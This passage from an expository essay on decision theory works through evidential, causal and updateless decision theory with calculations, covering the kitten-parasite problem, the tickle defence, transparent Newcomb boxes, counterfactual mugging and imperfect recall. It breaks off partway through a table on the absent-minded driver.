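The paper lists the causal agent's choice without showing the calculation. After meeting a kitten, the causal agent puts its probability of infection at 0.1 / 0.6 = 1/6, so petting it is worth −2/3 and refraining is worth −5/3. Skipping the doctor is worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−2/3) = −4.4, so the agent sees the doctor.

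SAEDT's value of −4.29 leads to the right decision here, but it is too high. An agent that skips the doctor has an even chance of infection, and should expect −5 if it never pets anything. The SAEDT agent counts on the good news it will get later from not petting the kitten, but ignores that news when it forecasts whether it will meet one.

### An action that changes nothing

According to Everitt and colleagues, the policy-evidential agent skips the doctor because it knows that it would not pet a kitten, and takes this as a sign of health before any kitten has appeared. The arithmetic doesn't quite support this explanation, because the decision depends on the idle action. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the idle action in the plan. The value of skipping the doctor becomes −(200q + 10) / (20q + 21). The paper has only the case q = 0.5, but its model gives the others as well:

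| Probability of the idle action | Value of skipping under SPEDT | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −30/23 ≈ −1.30 | Skip the doctor |
| 0.5 | −110/31 ≈ −3.55 | Skip the doctor |
| 0.7 | −30/7 ≈ −4.29 | See the doctor |
| 1 | −210/41 ≈ −5.12 | See the doctor |

The decision changes at q = 37/60, or about 0.62. If an agent that meets no kitten has nothing left to decide, the natural choice is q = 1, and the policy-evidential agent then sees the doctor like everybody else.

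The reason is that SPEDT conditions on the agent's behaviour matching its plan. An agent that meets a kitten leaves it alone with probability 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.7. If the idle action also has probability 0.7, the plan is equally likely to match the agent's behaviour with or without a kitten, so conditioning on the match doesn't change the probability of a kitten, and SPEDT agrees with SAEDT. Conditioning makes the no-kitten histories less likely if the idle action's probability is below 0.7, and more likely if it is above 0.7.

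With q = 1, an agent that meets no kitten is certain to match the plan, because it never faces the choice. Most infected agents meet no kitten, so infected agents match the plan with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, while healthy agents match it with probability 0.80. Planning never to pet a kitten therefore raises the probability of infection from 0.5 to 21/41, or about 0.51, even though leaving an actual kitten alone is strong evidence of health.

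The idle action also allows the trick that the time-consistency clause was supposed to prevent. Suppose an agent that meets no kitten either hums or stays silent, and the model gives humming a probability of 0.1. Skipping the doctor is worth −1.30 under a plan that includes humming and −4.87 under the same plan with silence. By planning to hum, the agent makes the unwelcome no-kitten branch improbable. Unlike the plan to dance in the rain, this plan is time consistent, because the agent is indifferent between humming and silence.

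### Behaviour and disposition

The verbal explanation fits a different calculation. Suppose that every agent has a settled disposition to pet kittens or not, before it meets any, and that 80% of infected agents and 20% of healthy ones are disposed to pet. Given a disposition not to pet, the probability of infection is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2.

The agent won't pet anything, so skipping the doctor is worth −10 × 0.2 = −2. What the agent would do without a kitten makes no difference. The probability of infection given an unpetted kitten is 1/21, as before. The two readings differ only about an agent whose plan hasn't been tested.

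So the policy-evidential agent's decision to skip the doctor is secure if a policy is a disposition, but depends on an arbitrary number if a policy is a pattern of behaviour. However, the model gives probabilities only for what agents do, so the disposition reading requires us to add a fact about what an infected agent who met no kitten would have done if it had met one. If the 0.8 came from something like a mental coin toss at the sight of the kitten, there would be no earlier disposition to condition on.

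Reading policies as dispositions doesn't lead to a better decision either. It makes the policy-evidential agent more confident in the same mistake, which is to skip the doctor. Following EDT doesn't protect anyone from the parasite, so agents that skip the doctor and never pet a kitten will average −5, whereas going to the doctor loses only 4.

### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells, who developed the tickle defence in the early 1980s, argued that EDT, properly applied, doesn't make this kind of mistake at all. On his account, something like a parasite can lead a rational agent to pet a kitten only by changing what the agent believes or wants. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, writes the argument in symbols. Let C be the common cause, which here is the infection, let A be the act, and let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Eells assumes that

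P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not C).

Independence is symmetric, so P(C | A, T) = P(C | T). An agent that knows T gets no further evidence of infection from the act.

Suppose that 80% of infected agents and 20% of healthy ones feel a strong pull towards kittens, that the parasite affects petting in no other way, and that petting is worth 1 to everyone. An agent that notices the pull puts its probability of infection at 0.8 before it decides. Petting is then worth −7 and refraining −8. For an agent that feels no pull, petting is worth −1 and refraining −2. Both agents pet the kitten, as CDT recommends. The agent that feels the pull has already learned from it that it is probably infected, and refraining wouldn't lower that probability.

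Arif Ahmed accepts this defence for cases such as the smoking lesion, although he one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. Eells himself thought it covered both.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, points out that Eells's account doesn't explain how the agent comes to know its motives by the time it acts. Brian Skyrms had tried to explain this with a model of deliberation in which the agent starts undecided and shifts its probability of acting towards whichever act looks better. The correlation between act and hidden state fades as the agent becomes sure of what it will do. Skyrms showed that this process can stall in Newcomb's problem, and the same can happen with the kitten. Petting looks better only when the gap between the two infection probabilities is below 0.1. Let p be the agent's current probability of petting, and suppose for illustration that the gap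 is 2.4p(1 − p), which is 0.6 when p is one half. The agent leans towards refraining, so p falls and the gap shrinks. At p ≈ 0.044 the gap is exactly 0.1 and the acts tie. If p fell further, petting would look better and p would rise again. The agent gets stuck there, almost resolved to leave the kitten alone, and EDT still doesn't agree with CDT.

Huttegger's repair lets the agent keep examining its motives when the acts tie, since a remaining correlation means there may be more to learn. The gap then keeps shrinking, petting becomes the better option, and the agent becomes certain that it will pet. In Newcomb's problem, the same process ends in two-boxing. The repair fails for an agent that believes its choices have causes beyond its beliefs, its desires and its decision rule. Lewis had made a similar point. He granted that the defence works for a fully rational agent with full self-knowledge,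 but thought that a theory of decision should also advise people who lack these. Huttegger replies that we should compare the best versions of the two theories, and that agents need access to their own beliefs and desires to use either one.

That is a fair reply about theories in general, but a parasite in the brain is just the sort of thing that might influence behaviour in ways its host can't notice. The agreement may not extend to every problem either. Khan applies Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus, a problem in which Death has predicted which of two cities the agent will be in tomorrow and will wait there. Each city looks worse as soon as the agent leans towards it. Khan proves that the details of how the correlation fades don't affect where deliberation ends in Newcomb's problem. They do affect it in Death in Damascus, where evidential and causal deliberation end in the same place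 only under further assumptions that she finds questionable.

### Does the defence work for a whole policy?

Eells's argument was about a single act, but it carries over easily to policies if a policy is a disposition. An agent's motives determine what it is disposed to do, so an agent that knows its motives learns nothing more from its plan. Whether it sees the doctor then depends on whether it feels the pull, which seems sensible. Skipping the doctor and petting any kitten it meets is worth −7.64 to an agent that feels the pull, so it sees the doctor, and −1.16 to an agent that doesn't, so it stays at home.

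The agent might also feel the pull only when it sees a kitten, which is too late to help it decide about the doctor. But an agent that accepts the tickle defence can foresee that it will pet the kitten whether or not it feels the pull. Its plan to pet the kitten is then no evidence of infection. Skipping the doctor is worth −4.4, so the agent goes to the doctor, as a causal agent would.

If a policy is a pattern of behaviour, knowing one's motives is not enough. Self-knowledge makes the probability of the planned second action independent of the hidden state, but that probability can still vary with the first observation. Suppose an agent has noticed the pull, so its probability of infection is 0.8. It thinks it is 95% likely to pet a kitten if it meets one, infected or not, and 50% likely to perform the planned idle action otherwise. Given the plan to pet, its probability of infection falls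 to about 0.71. The agent has learned nothing about its health, but it is more likely to act as planned if it meets a kitten, and infected agents seldom meet kittens. Everitt and colleagues note that SPEDT can disagree with both other theories even in a model with a single hidden state, where there is nothing for a tickle to reveal.

Isaacs and Levinstein argue that the defence also fails for John, the prisoner who may pay to make later lights flash red. They hold that only his actual choice matters here, and that no feeling could replace it as evidence. A defender of Eells could reply that John might know his motives well enough to predict his choice. But if he were certain of his choice, EDT could not evaluate the alternative.

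### Robots that don't know what they want

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Abram Demski describes robots that can't read their own utility functions. (A steelman is the strongest version of somebody else's argument.) An artificial agent that could read its own might be ideal for the tickle defence. Demski thinks the original smoking lesion problem is badly posed, because it assumes that people with the lesion smoke more often, which can't be true if they all follow EDT and abstain. In his version, any correlation has to come from the agents' own calculations.

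There are equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10, and the others value it at −1 because of the expense. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys all the smoke-lovers, whether they smoke or not. Each robot uses its utility function to make decisions. But the part of the robot that holds its beliefs has no access to that function and can't watch the calculation, so the robot can learn what it likes only from what it does.

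The robots that dislike smoking smoke only when they try an action at random, say 1% of the time. If smoke-lovers always smoked, smoking would be an almost certain sign of being on the list, so an evidential smoke-lover would stop. If they too smoked only at random, smoking would be no sign of being on the list, and they would start. They settle at smoking about 1.5% of the time, where the probability of destruction is ten percentage points higher given smoking than given abstaining. Causal smoke-lovers smoke, while evidential ones nearly always give up a pleasure worth 10, and the hunter destroys them anyway.

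Demski thinks ranking policies by the prior doesn't help the evidential robots, because they lack a more ignorant point of view to go back to. One reply proposed that the robots adopt a program that consults their true utility function and smokes only if they enjoy it. Demski answered that the robots that dislike smoking would refuse, because they value smoking at −1 and, as far as they know, they might be smoke-lovers, in which case the program would smoke.

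Another reply used the same kind of ignorance against CDT. Suppose that the robots don't mind being destroyed, and that smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover if the hunter then destroys it, but −90 if it survives, because it would become very ill. Abstaining is worth 0. The other robots never want to smoke. Since the hunter destroys every smoke-lover, a smoke-lover does best to smoke. A causal smoke-lover that thinks it has a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstains. An evidential smoke-lover reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so it expects 10 from smoking and smokes.

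Not everyone agreed that CDT is wrong here. One can imagine a magic sword that helps good people do heroic things and torments evil people with itching. Someone who can't tell which kind of person they are, and who thinks most people are evil, would be wise to leave it alone. A person who felt a warm glow at the thought of using the sword could take this as a sign of being good, but that feeling would be another tickle, which the example rules out.

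A third diagnosis is that the calculation is at fault. A smoke-lover gives some probability to not being one, but values every outcome using a smoke-lover's utilities. If every robot averaged over both utility functions instead, they would all do the same calculation and make the same choice, so the choice would not be evidence about what kind of robot they were. In Demski's original case they would all smoke, for an average gain of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5. This removes the evidential problem, but the robots that dislike smoking have to smoke too.

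Demski concedes that his robots are badly designed, though he doesn't think the design is unrealistic as an extrapolation from existing AI systems. His example is therefore an objection to EDT for agents that can't condition on everything that drives their choices, which is close to the limit that Huttegger put on the tickle defence. Demski has since moved towards EDT. In a later post, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he argues that if an agent's expectations about what would happen if it acted differ from its expectations given that it acts, a bookmaker could sell it a set of bets that together lose money. He concludes that the conditional probabilities EDT uses are the right ones.

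## Transparent boxes and counterfactual mugging

In several cases so far, such as John's red lights and Weatherson's coin, an evidential agent would have done better by choosing its whole policy before it observed anything. Updateless decision theory (UDT) tells the agent to do this and then carry out the policy.

### Choosing the policy first

Let P be the agent's prior, and let w run over the complete courses that events might take, including everything the agent sees and does. The value of a policy p is

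EU(p) = Σ_w P(w | my policy is p) · u(w).

The agent picks the policy with the highest value. When it later observes something, it performs the act that the policy assigns to that observation. The formula is the same as EDT's, except that it is applied to a whole policy instead of a single act and uses the prior instead of the agent's current beliefs.

The idea goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong that did not yet use the name UDT. Dai treats the agent as a program that takes all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs the agent's program, perhaps in several places. For each possible output, the agent works out what would happen in the world if its program returned that output on that input, and it returns the output with the best result. Unlike a Bayesian updater, it does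 not discard the worlds that the input rules out or rescale the probabilities of the rest. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) describes a later version, which chooses the whole mapping from inputs to outputs before any input arrives. The difference between the two versions, UDT 1.0 and 1.1, matters only when an agent's responses to different inputs must be coordinated.

In Dai's UDT, a "mathematical intuition" module works out what would follow from each output. Dai calls the design of this module an open problem. If the module uses conditional probabilities, UDT becomes a form of EDT that evaluates policies using the prior.

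Unlike a policy-evidential agent (SPEDT), a UDT agent forecasts from its prior, and it carries out the prescribed action even if another one looks better when it acts. Its policy also has to be a fact about its program, because the predictors in this section respond to what an agent would do in situations it may never reach. UDT has no time-consistency clause to exclude the plan to dance in the rain, but on this reading the agent has no reason to prefer that plan, because the fact that a program would dance if it rained is no evidence about the weather.

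Choosing without updating sounds reckless, but in most situations a UDT agent acts as if it had updated. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Somebody draws them one by one, and before each draw the agent states a probability q that the ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. Suppose the first ball is red. The agent's response to seeing this affects its score only in the cases where the first ball is red, which make up half of the prior. In 4/9 of those cases the second ball is red too. The response therefore contributes

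½ × [4/9 · log q + 5/9 · log(1 − q)]

to the policy's value. This is highest at q = 4/9, which is also the updated probability. Updating would remove the factor of ½, but the best response would stay the same.

The two methods agree whenever the agent's response to an observation matters only if the agent makes that observation, and the policy doesn't change how likely the observation is. The philosopher William MacAskill seems to miss this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), which discusses a close relative of UDT developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He imagines someone who thought he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tasted both and found the opposite. MacAskill argues that going by the prior would mean choosing avocado. Abram Demski replied that the best policy by the prior is to taste both and then eat whichever is nicer.

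### Transparent boxes

Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The agent sees $1,000 in the small box and either $1 million or nothing in the large one, then takes either the large box alone or both. What the agent does may depend on what it sees, which depends on the prediction, so the predictor has to consider what the agent would do in a specific situation. In one version, the predictor considers what the agent would do if it saw that the large box was empty, and in another, if it saw that the box was full. In both versions, the predictor puts in the $1 million if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind in that situation.

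With an error rate of 0.01, the four policies have these prior expected values in dollars:

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Predictor asks about an empty box | Predictor asks about a full box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | 10,990 | 990,010 |
| Take the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | 990,990 | 10,010 |
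| Take the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |

For example, if the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, an agent that takes the $1,000 only when the other box is full gets an expected 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,990.

An action-level evidential agent sees the boxes before it chooses, so it takes the $1,000 whether the other box is full or empty, just as it would after looking into the opaque box. SPEDT and CDT again agree, so all three theories lead to the last row of the table and an average of $11,000. An agent that applies EDT to policies from its prior averages $990,990 or $990,010, depending on the predictor's question. It does better than the others as long as the predictor's error rate is at least slightly below one half.

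The policy-level agent gives up money in different circumstances in the two versions. When the predictor asks about a full box, the agent usually finds the million and leaves the $1,000 beside it. If it finds the large box empty, it takes the $1,000, since the prediction didn't depend on that response. When the predictor asks about an empty box, the agent takes everything if the large box is full. But one time in a hundred it finds the large box empty, and then it leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing. UDT recommends leaving the $1,000 beside an empty box only in this second version, though this is often given as its verdict on transparent boxes in general.

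The predictor could also require the agent to leave the $1,000 in both situations. Always leaving it is then worth $990,000, and every other policy is worth at most $11,000.

If the predictor never makes mistakes, an agent that would leave the $1,000 beside an empty box never sees an empty box. Its policy costs it nothing, and anyone who does see an empty box must have a different policy. Some people find this a convincing reason to leave the $1,000. Others reply that someone looking at an empty box can't make it full by walking away from $1,000. The agent faces that situation only when a fallible predictor makes a mistake, and it then loses $1,000.

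### Counterfactual mugging

In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the agent makes a sacrifice and gets nothing for it. A reliable and honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The agent first hears of all this when the predictor tells it that the coin has landed heads. (Nesov's amounts were $100 and $10,000, and tails was the losing side.)

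By the prior, the two policies are worth

pay: ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = 45

refuse: ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0

After heads, paying is worth −10 and refusing is worth 0. A UDT agent pays the $10, while SAEDT, SPEDT and CDT refuse. If the predictor has an error rate of e, the paying policy's expected value under the prior exceeds the refusing policy's by 45 − 100e, so paying is the better policy if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time.

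Nesov rules out the usual reasons for paying. The agent will never meet the predictor again, so it can't be building a reputation. It had no warning, so it couldn't have signed a contract that would penalise refusal. He also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in practically all branches of a quantum multiverse, so no other version of the agent collects the prize. The policy also doesn't reduce the chance of bad news, because half of all agents see heads whether they would pay or not. With transparent boxes, by contrast, a policy-level agent makes the empty box rare.

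*Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, points out that agents that follow CDT or EDT would agree to pay if asked before the toss, so they would have a reason to bind or rewrite themselves in advance. Nesov asks whether an agent that has missed this opportunity should behave as if it had taken it.

One reader of Nesov's post suggested a more familiar case. A lottery with a $10,000 prize has two tickets left at $100 each. A man is out when the seller calls, so his neighbour buys one of the tickets for him, and it loses. Several people thought the man should pay his neighbour back, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when the neighbour bought it. But unlike in counterfactual mugging, the man has to go on living next door to the neighbour, and the neighbour might have given him the winnings even if he was unwilling to pay for a losing ticket. Without these differences, the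 case for paying is much less obvious.

Another variant removes the gamble. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $10, then gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid after the other result. An agent that would pay after either result is certain to gain $90, while one that would refuse after either result gets nothing. A causal agent refuses, because its payment doesn't cause the prize. An action-level evidential agent may well pay, because paying after heads is evidence that it would have paid after tails. It pays if this evidence raises the probability of the prize by more than 0.1. So this variant is a better argument against CDT than against EDT. In Nesov's original problem, by contrast, an agent that has seen heads knows it won't receive the prize, so its payment can't be evidence that it will.

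### One question or two

The values of 45 and −10 are both correct because they measure different things. MacAskill uses this to deny that theories like UDT compete with EDT and CDT. He distinguishes a standard for judging acts from a procedure for making decisions. In chess, the standard of success is checkmate, but a player who thinks about nothing else will play badly. EDT and CDT are standards for acts, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which procedure would serve an agent best over its life, so MacAskill thinks their theory is "not playing the same game". He suggests applying one's favourite theory separately to acts, characters and anything else one wants to evaluate. On this view, it may be right to be the sort of agent that pays the mugger and also wrong to pay.

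Others make similar distinctions. Demski reports that the philosopher Daniel Herrmann regards UDT as a theory of the best policy and EDT as a theory of the best act. Cole Wyeth separates three subjects: action theory concerns the best action, policy theory concerns the best policy when the environment may read that policy, and agent theory concerns the best way to build an agent out of physical parts with limited computing power. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) treats updateless choices as a kind of cooperation with one's past self, a consideration it places outside decision theory.

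MacAskill also argues directly against letting the policy decide the act. Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent that knows exactly what each act will bring should choose the act that brings the most. Paying the mugger violates this principle, but he gives a more vivid example in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because a simulation of the agent took Right, and it left a note saying so. MacAskill thinks taking Left is absurd.

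Suppose that burning to death is as bad as losing L dollars. If the agent's policy is to take Left even when it sees the bomb, it will almost never see one, so its expected loss is L/10²⁴. If its policy is to take Right, it loses about $100. Calculated from the prior, Left is therefore the better policy unless L is greater than 10²⁶.

This calculation assumes that the simulated agent also saw a bomb. One reader of MacAskill's essay pointed out that the story leaves this open. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, it would have taken Left, so an agent that does see a bomb must be facing one of the predictor's rare errors. Its response to the bomb had no influence on the prediction, so the best policy by the prior is to take Right when it sees one. As with the transparent boxes, we need to know what the predictor simulated. But MacAskill can specify that the simulated agent saw the bomb, and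 then a UDT agent has to take Left and burn.

Demski accepts this verdict. He argues that a case like this refers to other possible outcomes, so we are entitled to take them into account. His principle is that nobody should pose a decision problem without a definite way of putting agents into it. He has since developed this into an account of what a decision problem is. He uses "decision point" for what philosophers usually call a decision problem, namely a state of belief together with a set of available acts. A decision procedure takes a decision point and returns an act. A decision problem, in his sense, takes a whole decision procedure, runs it at one or more decision points, and returns a world and a utility. It has no access to the procedure's code, but it can use what the procedure would do in situations that never arise, as a predictor does.

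With this definition we can work out what happens when agents with a given procedure face a given problem. Demski calls the problem calibrated for a procedure if the agent's beliefs match what then happens. The kitten problem is not calibrated for CDT. If everyone in it follows CDT, everyone pets the kitten, and half of those who pet it are infected, not the 80% stated in the problem. Demski thinks it unfair to criticise a procedure for its performance in a problem that agents using it could never face. But agents with any procedure can face the transparent boxes. The predictor works out what the procedure would do, fills the box or leaves it empty, and shows it to the agent. It is therefore fair to compare the agent that averages $11,000 with the one that averages $990,000.

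Calibration causes some difficulty for EDT because a calibrated agent gives probability zero to acts it will not choose, and EDT can't evaluate such acts. Demski thinks there are several ways around this. A more basic objection is Lewis's point that a decision theory should also advise people who lack self-knowledge. Demski replies that nobody designs an agent with such flaws on purpose, but he admits that real agents are often miscalibrated and would need a theory of how they learn.

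A stricter kind of calibration requires the agent's beliefs to be correct whenever anyone runs its decision procedure, including inside a predictor. Suppose that if the coin lands tails, the mugger makes its prediction by simulating an agent that seems to see heads. An agent that seems to see heads then can't be sure the coin landed heads. If it thinks it is equally likely to be the real agent or the simulated one, and it cares about the real agent's money either way, paying is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = 45, even after it has updated on everything it knows, so an ordinary evidential agent would pay. This argument works only for predictors that run a copy of the agent. If the predictor had only read the agent's diary, the agent would have no reason to think it might be a copy.

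Demski prefers the weaker kind of calibration because it covers more problems, including the ones that motivated UDT. He argues that if we also agree to judge procedures by their average performance, UDT is optimal and the disagreement is no longer about which question to ask. But when we judge procedures by their average performance, we are already asking about the policy. MacAskill could accept every number in the table of transparent boxes and still hold that someone who sees the million should take the extra $1,000. Calibration shows that the comparison between policies is fair, but not that the best policy determines which act is rational.

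Much the same is true of arguments from success. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares decision theory to an experiment in which one must choose what to vary. If we vary the act and keep the contents of the boxes fixed, taking the $1,000 always leaves people $1,000 richer. If we vary the decision theory that people follow, those whose theory tells them to leave the $1,000 usually end up with a million, whether the large box is transparent or opaque. EDT makes its followers rich only when the box is opaque, so Greene doesn't think their riches vindicate it. He argues for varying the decision theory, because it would be odd if being rational were a further handicap once we had set aside false beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck. *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) accepts the odd result that taking both transparent boxes is rational, although most people who do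 it leave with only $1,000. MacAskill adds that the best theory to follow depends on the world, since nobody should follow a theory whose adherents get burned at the stake. Greene excludes such cases by requiring that rewards depend on people's choices, or on predictions of them, and not on the theory behind them. His argument is narrower than UDT, however, because he counts only what following a theory causes. If the prediction was made before the agent was born, he thinks the experiment no longer tests the agent's rationality.

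Demski's other argument is about what an agent is. An animal's parts work together, as when its heart pumps blood to the muscles it hunts with. He thinks an agent's decisions should likewise serve a common purpose, and that good advice should not set them against each other. An updating agent that heard of the mugger's game before the toss would spend up to $45 on a device to make itself pay, and after heads it would spend up to $10 to get rid of the device. The two-question view doesn't resolve this conflict, because an agent told that it should be a payer and that it should not pay still has to do one or the other.

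The strength of the argument depends on what counts as a conflict. One test that Demski considers is whether some other policy would be better at one of the agent's decision points and worse at none. By that test, refusing is a mistake when the predictor asks for $10 after either result, because always paying yields $90 whichever way the coin lands. In Nesov's original case, refusing passes the test, because switching to paying would gain the agent $100 after tails but lose it $10 after heads. Demski also allows that an agent may refuse the mugger without being in conflict with itself, if it cares only about what happens given how the coin really landed. So the argument from unity gives an agent a reason to pay the mugger only if it already values what it would have gained had the coin landed the other way.

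### Which prior?

EDT needs only the agent's current beliefs, and CDT needs those plus its beliefs about causes. UDT also needs a prior, which a decision problem doesn't supply. Demski concedes that this is a real drawback. Each calibrated problem has a best policy according to its own probabilities, but no single procedure is best in all of them. The drawback is minor for an agent that comes with a prior, as many Bayesian models of agents do. It is more serious for an agent whose basic concepts change as it learns, since its old prior may not cover the things it now cares about.

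Soon after Nesov's post, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) raised the question of where the ½ in the calculation comes from. The agent first learns that there was a fair coin when the predictor appears, after the coin has landed heads. The value of 45 is calculated as if the agent knew the rules of the game but not the result. The agent was never in that position, so somebody has to decide what it should pretend not to know.

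The choice of prior matters even more when the outcome depends on a mathematical fact instead of a coin flip. Suppose the predictor uses the millionth digit of pi, asks for $10 because the digit is odd, and would have given $100 if it had been even. If the agent's prior gives odd and even equal probability, a policy of paying has an expected value of $45. If its prior already includes all of arithmetic, an even digit has probability zero, and the expected value is −$10. Both agents follow UDT, which gives no reason to prefer either prior.

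A reader of Nesov's post showed the same dependence by inventing No-mega, who gives money to anyone who would have refused to pay the mugger. Suppose that No-mega gives $100, and that the agent will meet No-mega with probability r and the mugger otherwise. The policy of paying the mugger is worth 45(1 − r), and the policy of refusing is worth 100r, so paying is better only if r is below 9/29, or about 0.31. A UDT agent has to evaluate its policy using the probability it gave to No-mega beforehand, even if it is now standing in front of the mugger and has no reason to believe in No-mega. The agent can still pay if it thought No-mega much less likely than the mugger, but this requires an opinion about their relative probabilities, which most people have never formed.

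The prior could be the agent's actual opinion at some earlier time, but few adults would want to be bound by policies based on what they believed at the age of six. It could instead be an ur-prior, the probabilities an agent should have with no evidence. Christopher Meacham used ur-priors in a 2010 theory that resembles UDT, but left open whether to evaluate policies causally or evidentially. Greene thinks the causal version is needed to get medical cases like the smoking lesion right, but shows that it has trouble with Newcomb's problem. Committing oneself to one box causes the million to appear only if the prediction hasn't happened yet. With a near-perfect predictor, the theory recommends taking both boxes if the ur-prior probability that the prediction hasn't happened yet is below 0.001, and Greene doubts that an agent without evidence could have any definite probability for it. The evidential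 version avoids the problem, because a policy of taking one box is evidence of the million whether the prediction is past or future.

Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford thesis, offers a causal theory of policies that doesn't use ur-priors. The agent evaluates its policy as an intervention, and the policy is the earliest physical object that embodies the agent's decision procedure, such as its original source code. In Newcomb's problem, the source code causes both the prediction and the act, so the agent takes one box. A parasite is not an effect of the code, so the agent pets the kitten, whereas an evidential agent choosing a policy from its prior would leave the kitten alone if its prior linked infection to the disposition to pet. If a predictor goes only by nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English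 tend to take both, the code has no influence on the prediction, and Barnett's agent takes both boxes. Barnett also holds that the agent should not condition on anything it observed between the origin of its code and the act. It therefore pays the mugger, who tossed the coin after the code existed. Barnett admits to having no compelling argument for this in the mugger's case, and relies on an example in which ignoring evidence saves the agent's life. A driver who can read people's intentions finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will rescue him only if he will pay once they reach the city. Agents that follow CDT or EDT would not pay once they were safe, so the driver leaves them behind. This example differs from the mugging because the traveller who pays has already been rescued, while the agent that pays the mugger has received nothing.

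Demski suggests that an agent could carry its prior along with its current beliefs, as part of its state at each decision point, and revise the prior when it comes across possibilities it had never considered. It could then add No-mega to its prior on first hearing of him, but it would still have to decide how probable No-mega should have seemed beforehand.

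## Agents that forget: two buttons and the absent-minded driver

An agent with a settled prior can still do badly if it chooses its responses one at a time. This happens when the value of one response depends on what the agent does in another situation, and it can't check what it does there because it forgets. Game theorists call this kind of forgetting imperfect recall. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, point out that artificial agents may have imperfect recall by design. A program may have to delete private data, or run as many copies that can't share what they observe.

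### Two buttons

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) imagine an agent that chooses between a red and a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to choose again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

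Wei Dai's two versions of UDT treat this problem differently. UDT 1.0 chooses only its response to the observation o it has just made, while UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy p:

UDT 1.0: choose the action a with the highest Σ_w P(w | my response to o is a) · u(w)

UDT 1.1: choose the policy p with the highest Σ_w P(w | my policy is p) · u(w)

Suppose the agent thinks it presses green in the other round with probability g, whatever it does in this one. Green is then worth 10g and red 5(1 − g), so UDT 1.0 presses red if g is below 1/3. Red is the best reply to red, so an agent that expects to press red in the other round presses it in both, and its expectation is correct. UDT 1.1 compares policies for both rounds. Pressing green twice earns $10, pressing red twice earns $5, and the two policies that press different buttons earn nothing, so UDT 1.1 presses green.

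UDT 1.0's failure depends on the two rounds looking different to the agent. If nobody told the agent which round it was in, it would have only one response to choose, and it would press green. It would also press green if it were confident of choosing the same colour in both rounds.

That kind of confidence doesn't always help. In Dai's original example, two copies of an agent receive different inputs and must give different outputs. A copy that expects the other to give the same output expects to fail whatever it does. UDT 1.1 succeeds by assigning a different output to each input. As some readers objected, UDT 1.0 also succeeds if its "mathematical intuition" gives it suitable expectations about the other copy, but then whoever supplied those expectations has already solved the problem.

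Memory loss isn't essential either. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent sees a coin land and asks for $10 or $20. It gets the money only if it would have asked for the same amount after the other result. An agent using UDT 1.0 asks for $10 if it thinks the probability that it would have asked for $20 after the other result is below 1/3.

An agent that chooses each response while holding the others fixed can get stuck at any policy that no single change would improve. For evidential agents, Tewolde and colleagues identify these policies with the Nash equilibria of a team game, in which a separate player controls each response and all players receive the same payoff. The best policy is always one of these equilibria, but "red twice" is also one. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) likewise treats a team with limited communication as an example of imperfect recall.

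Choosing the whole policy at once avoids this trap, but it can require an enormous calculation. Tewolde and colleagues show that with imperfect recall, it is NP-hard even to decide whether some policy reaches a given expected value, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large problem. Demski and colleagues think building a powerful agent that fixes all its responses in one computation is unrealistic, so they continue to study UDT 1.0, including whether an agent that uses it would choose to rewrite itself.

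### The driver's plan

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the best-known problem about forgetting. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a motorway. The first exit leads to a dangerous area (worth 0), the second leads home (worth 4), and if he passes both he has to spend the night in a motel (worth 1). The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

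He can't plan to continue at the first intersection and exit at the second. He can, however, toss a weighted coin at each intersection. If he continues with probability c, these are the possible trips:

| Trip | Probability | Intersections reached | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit at the first intersection | 1 − c | 1 | 0 |
| Continue, then exit | c(1 − c) | 2 | 4 |
| Continue twice | c² | 2 | 1 |

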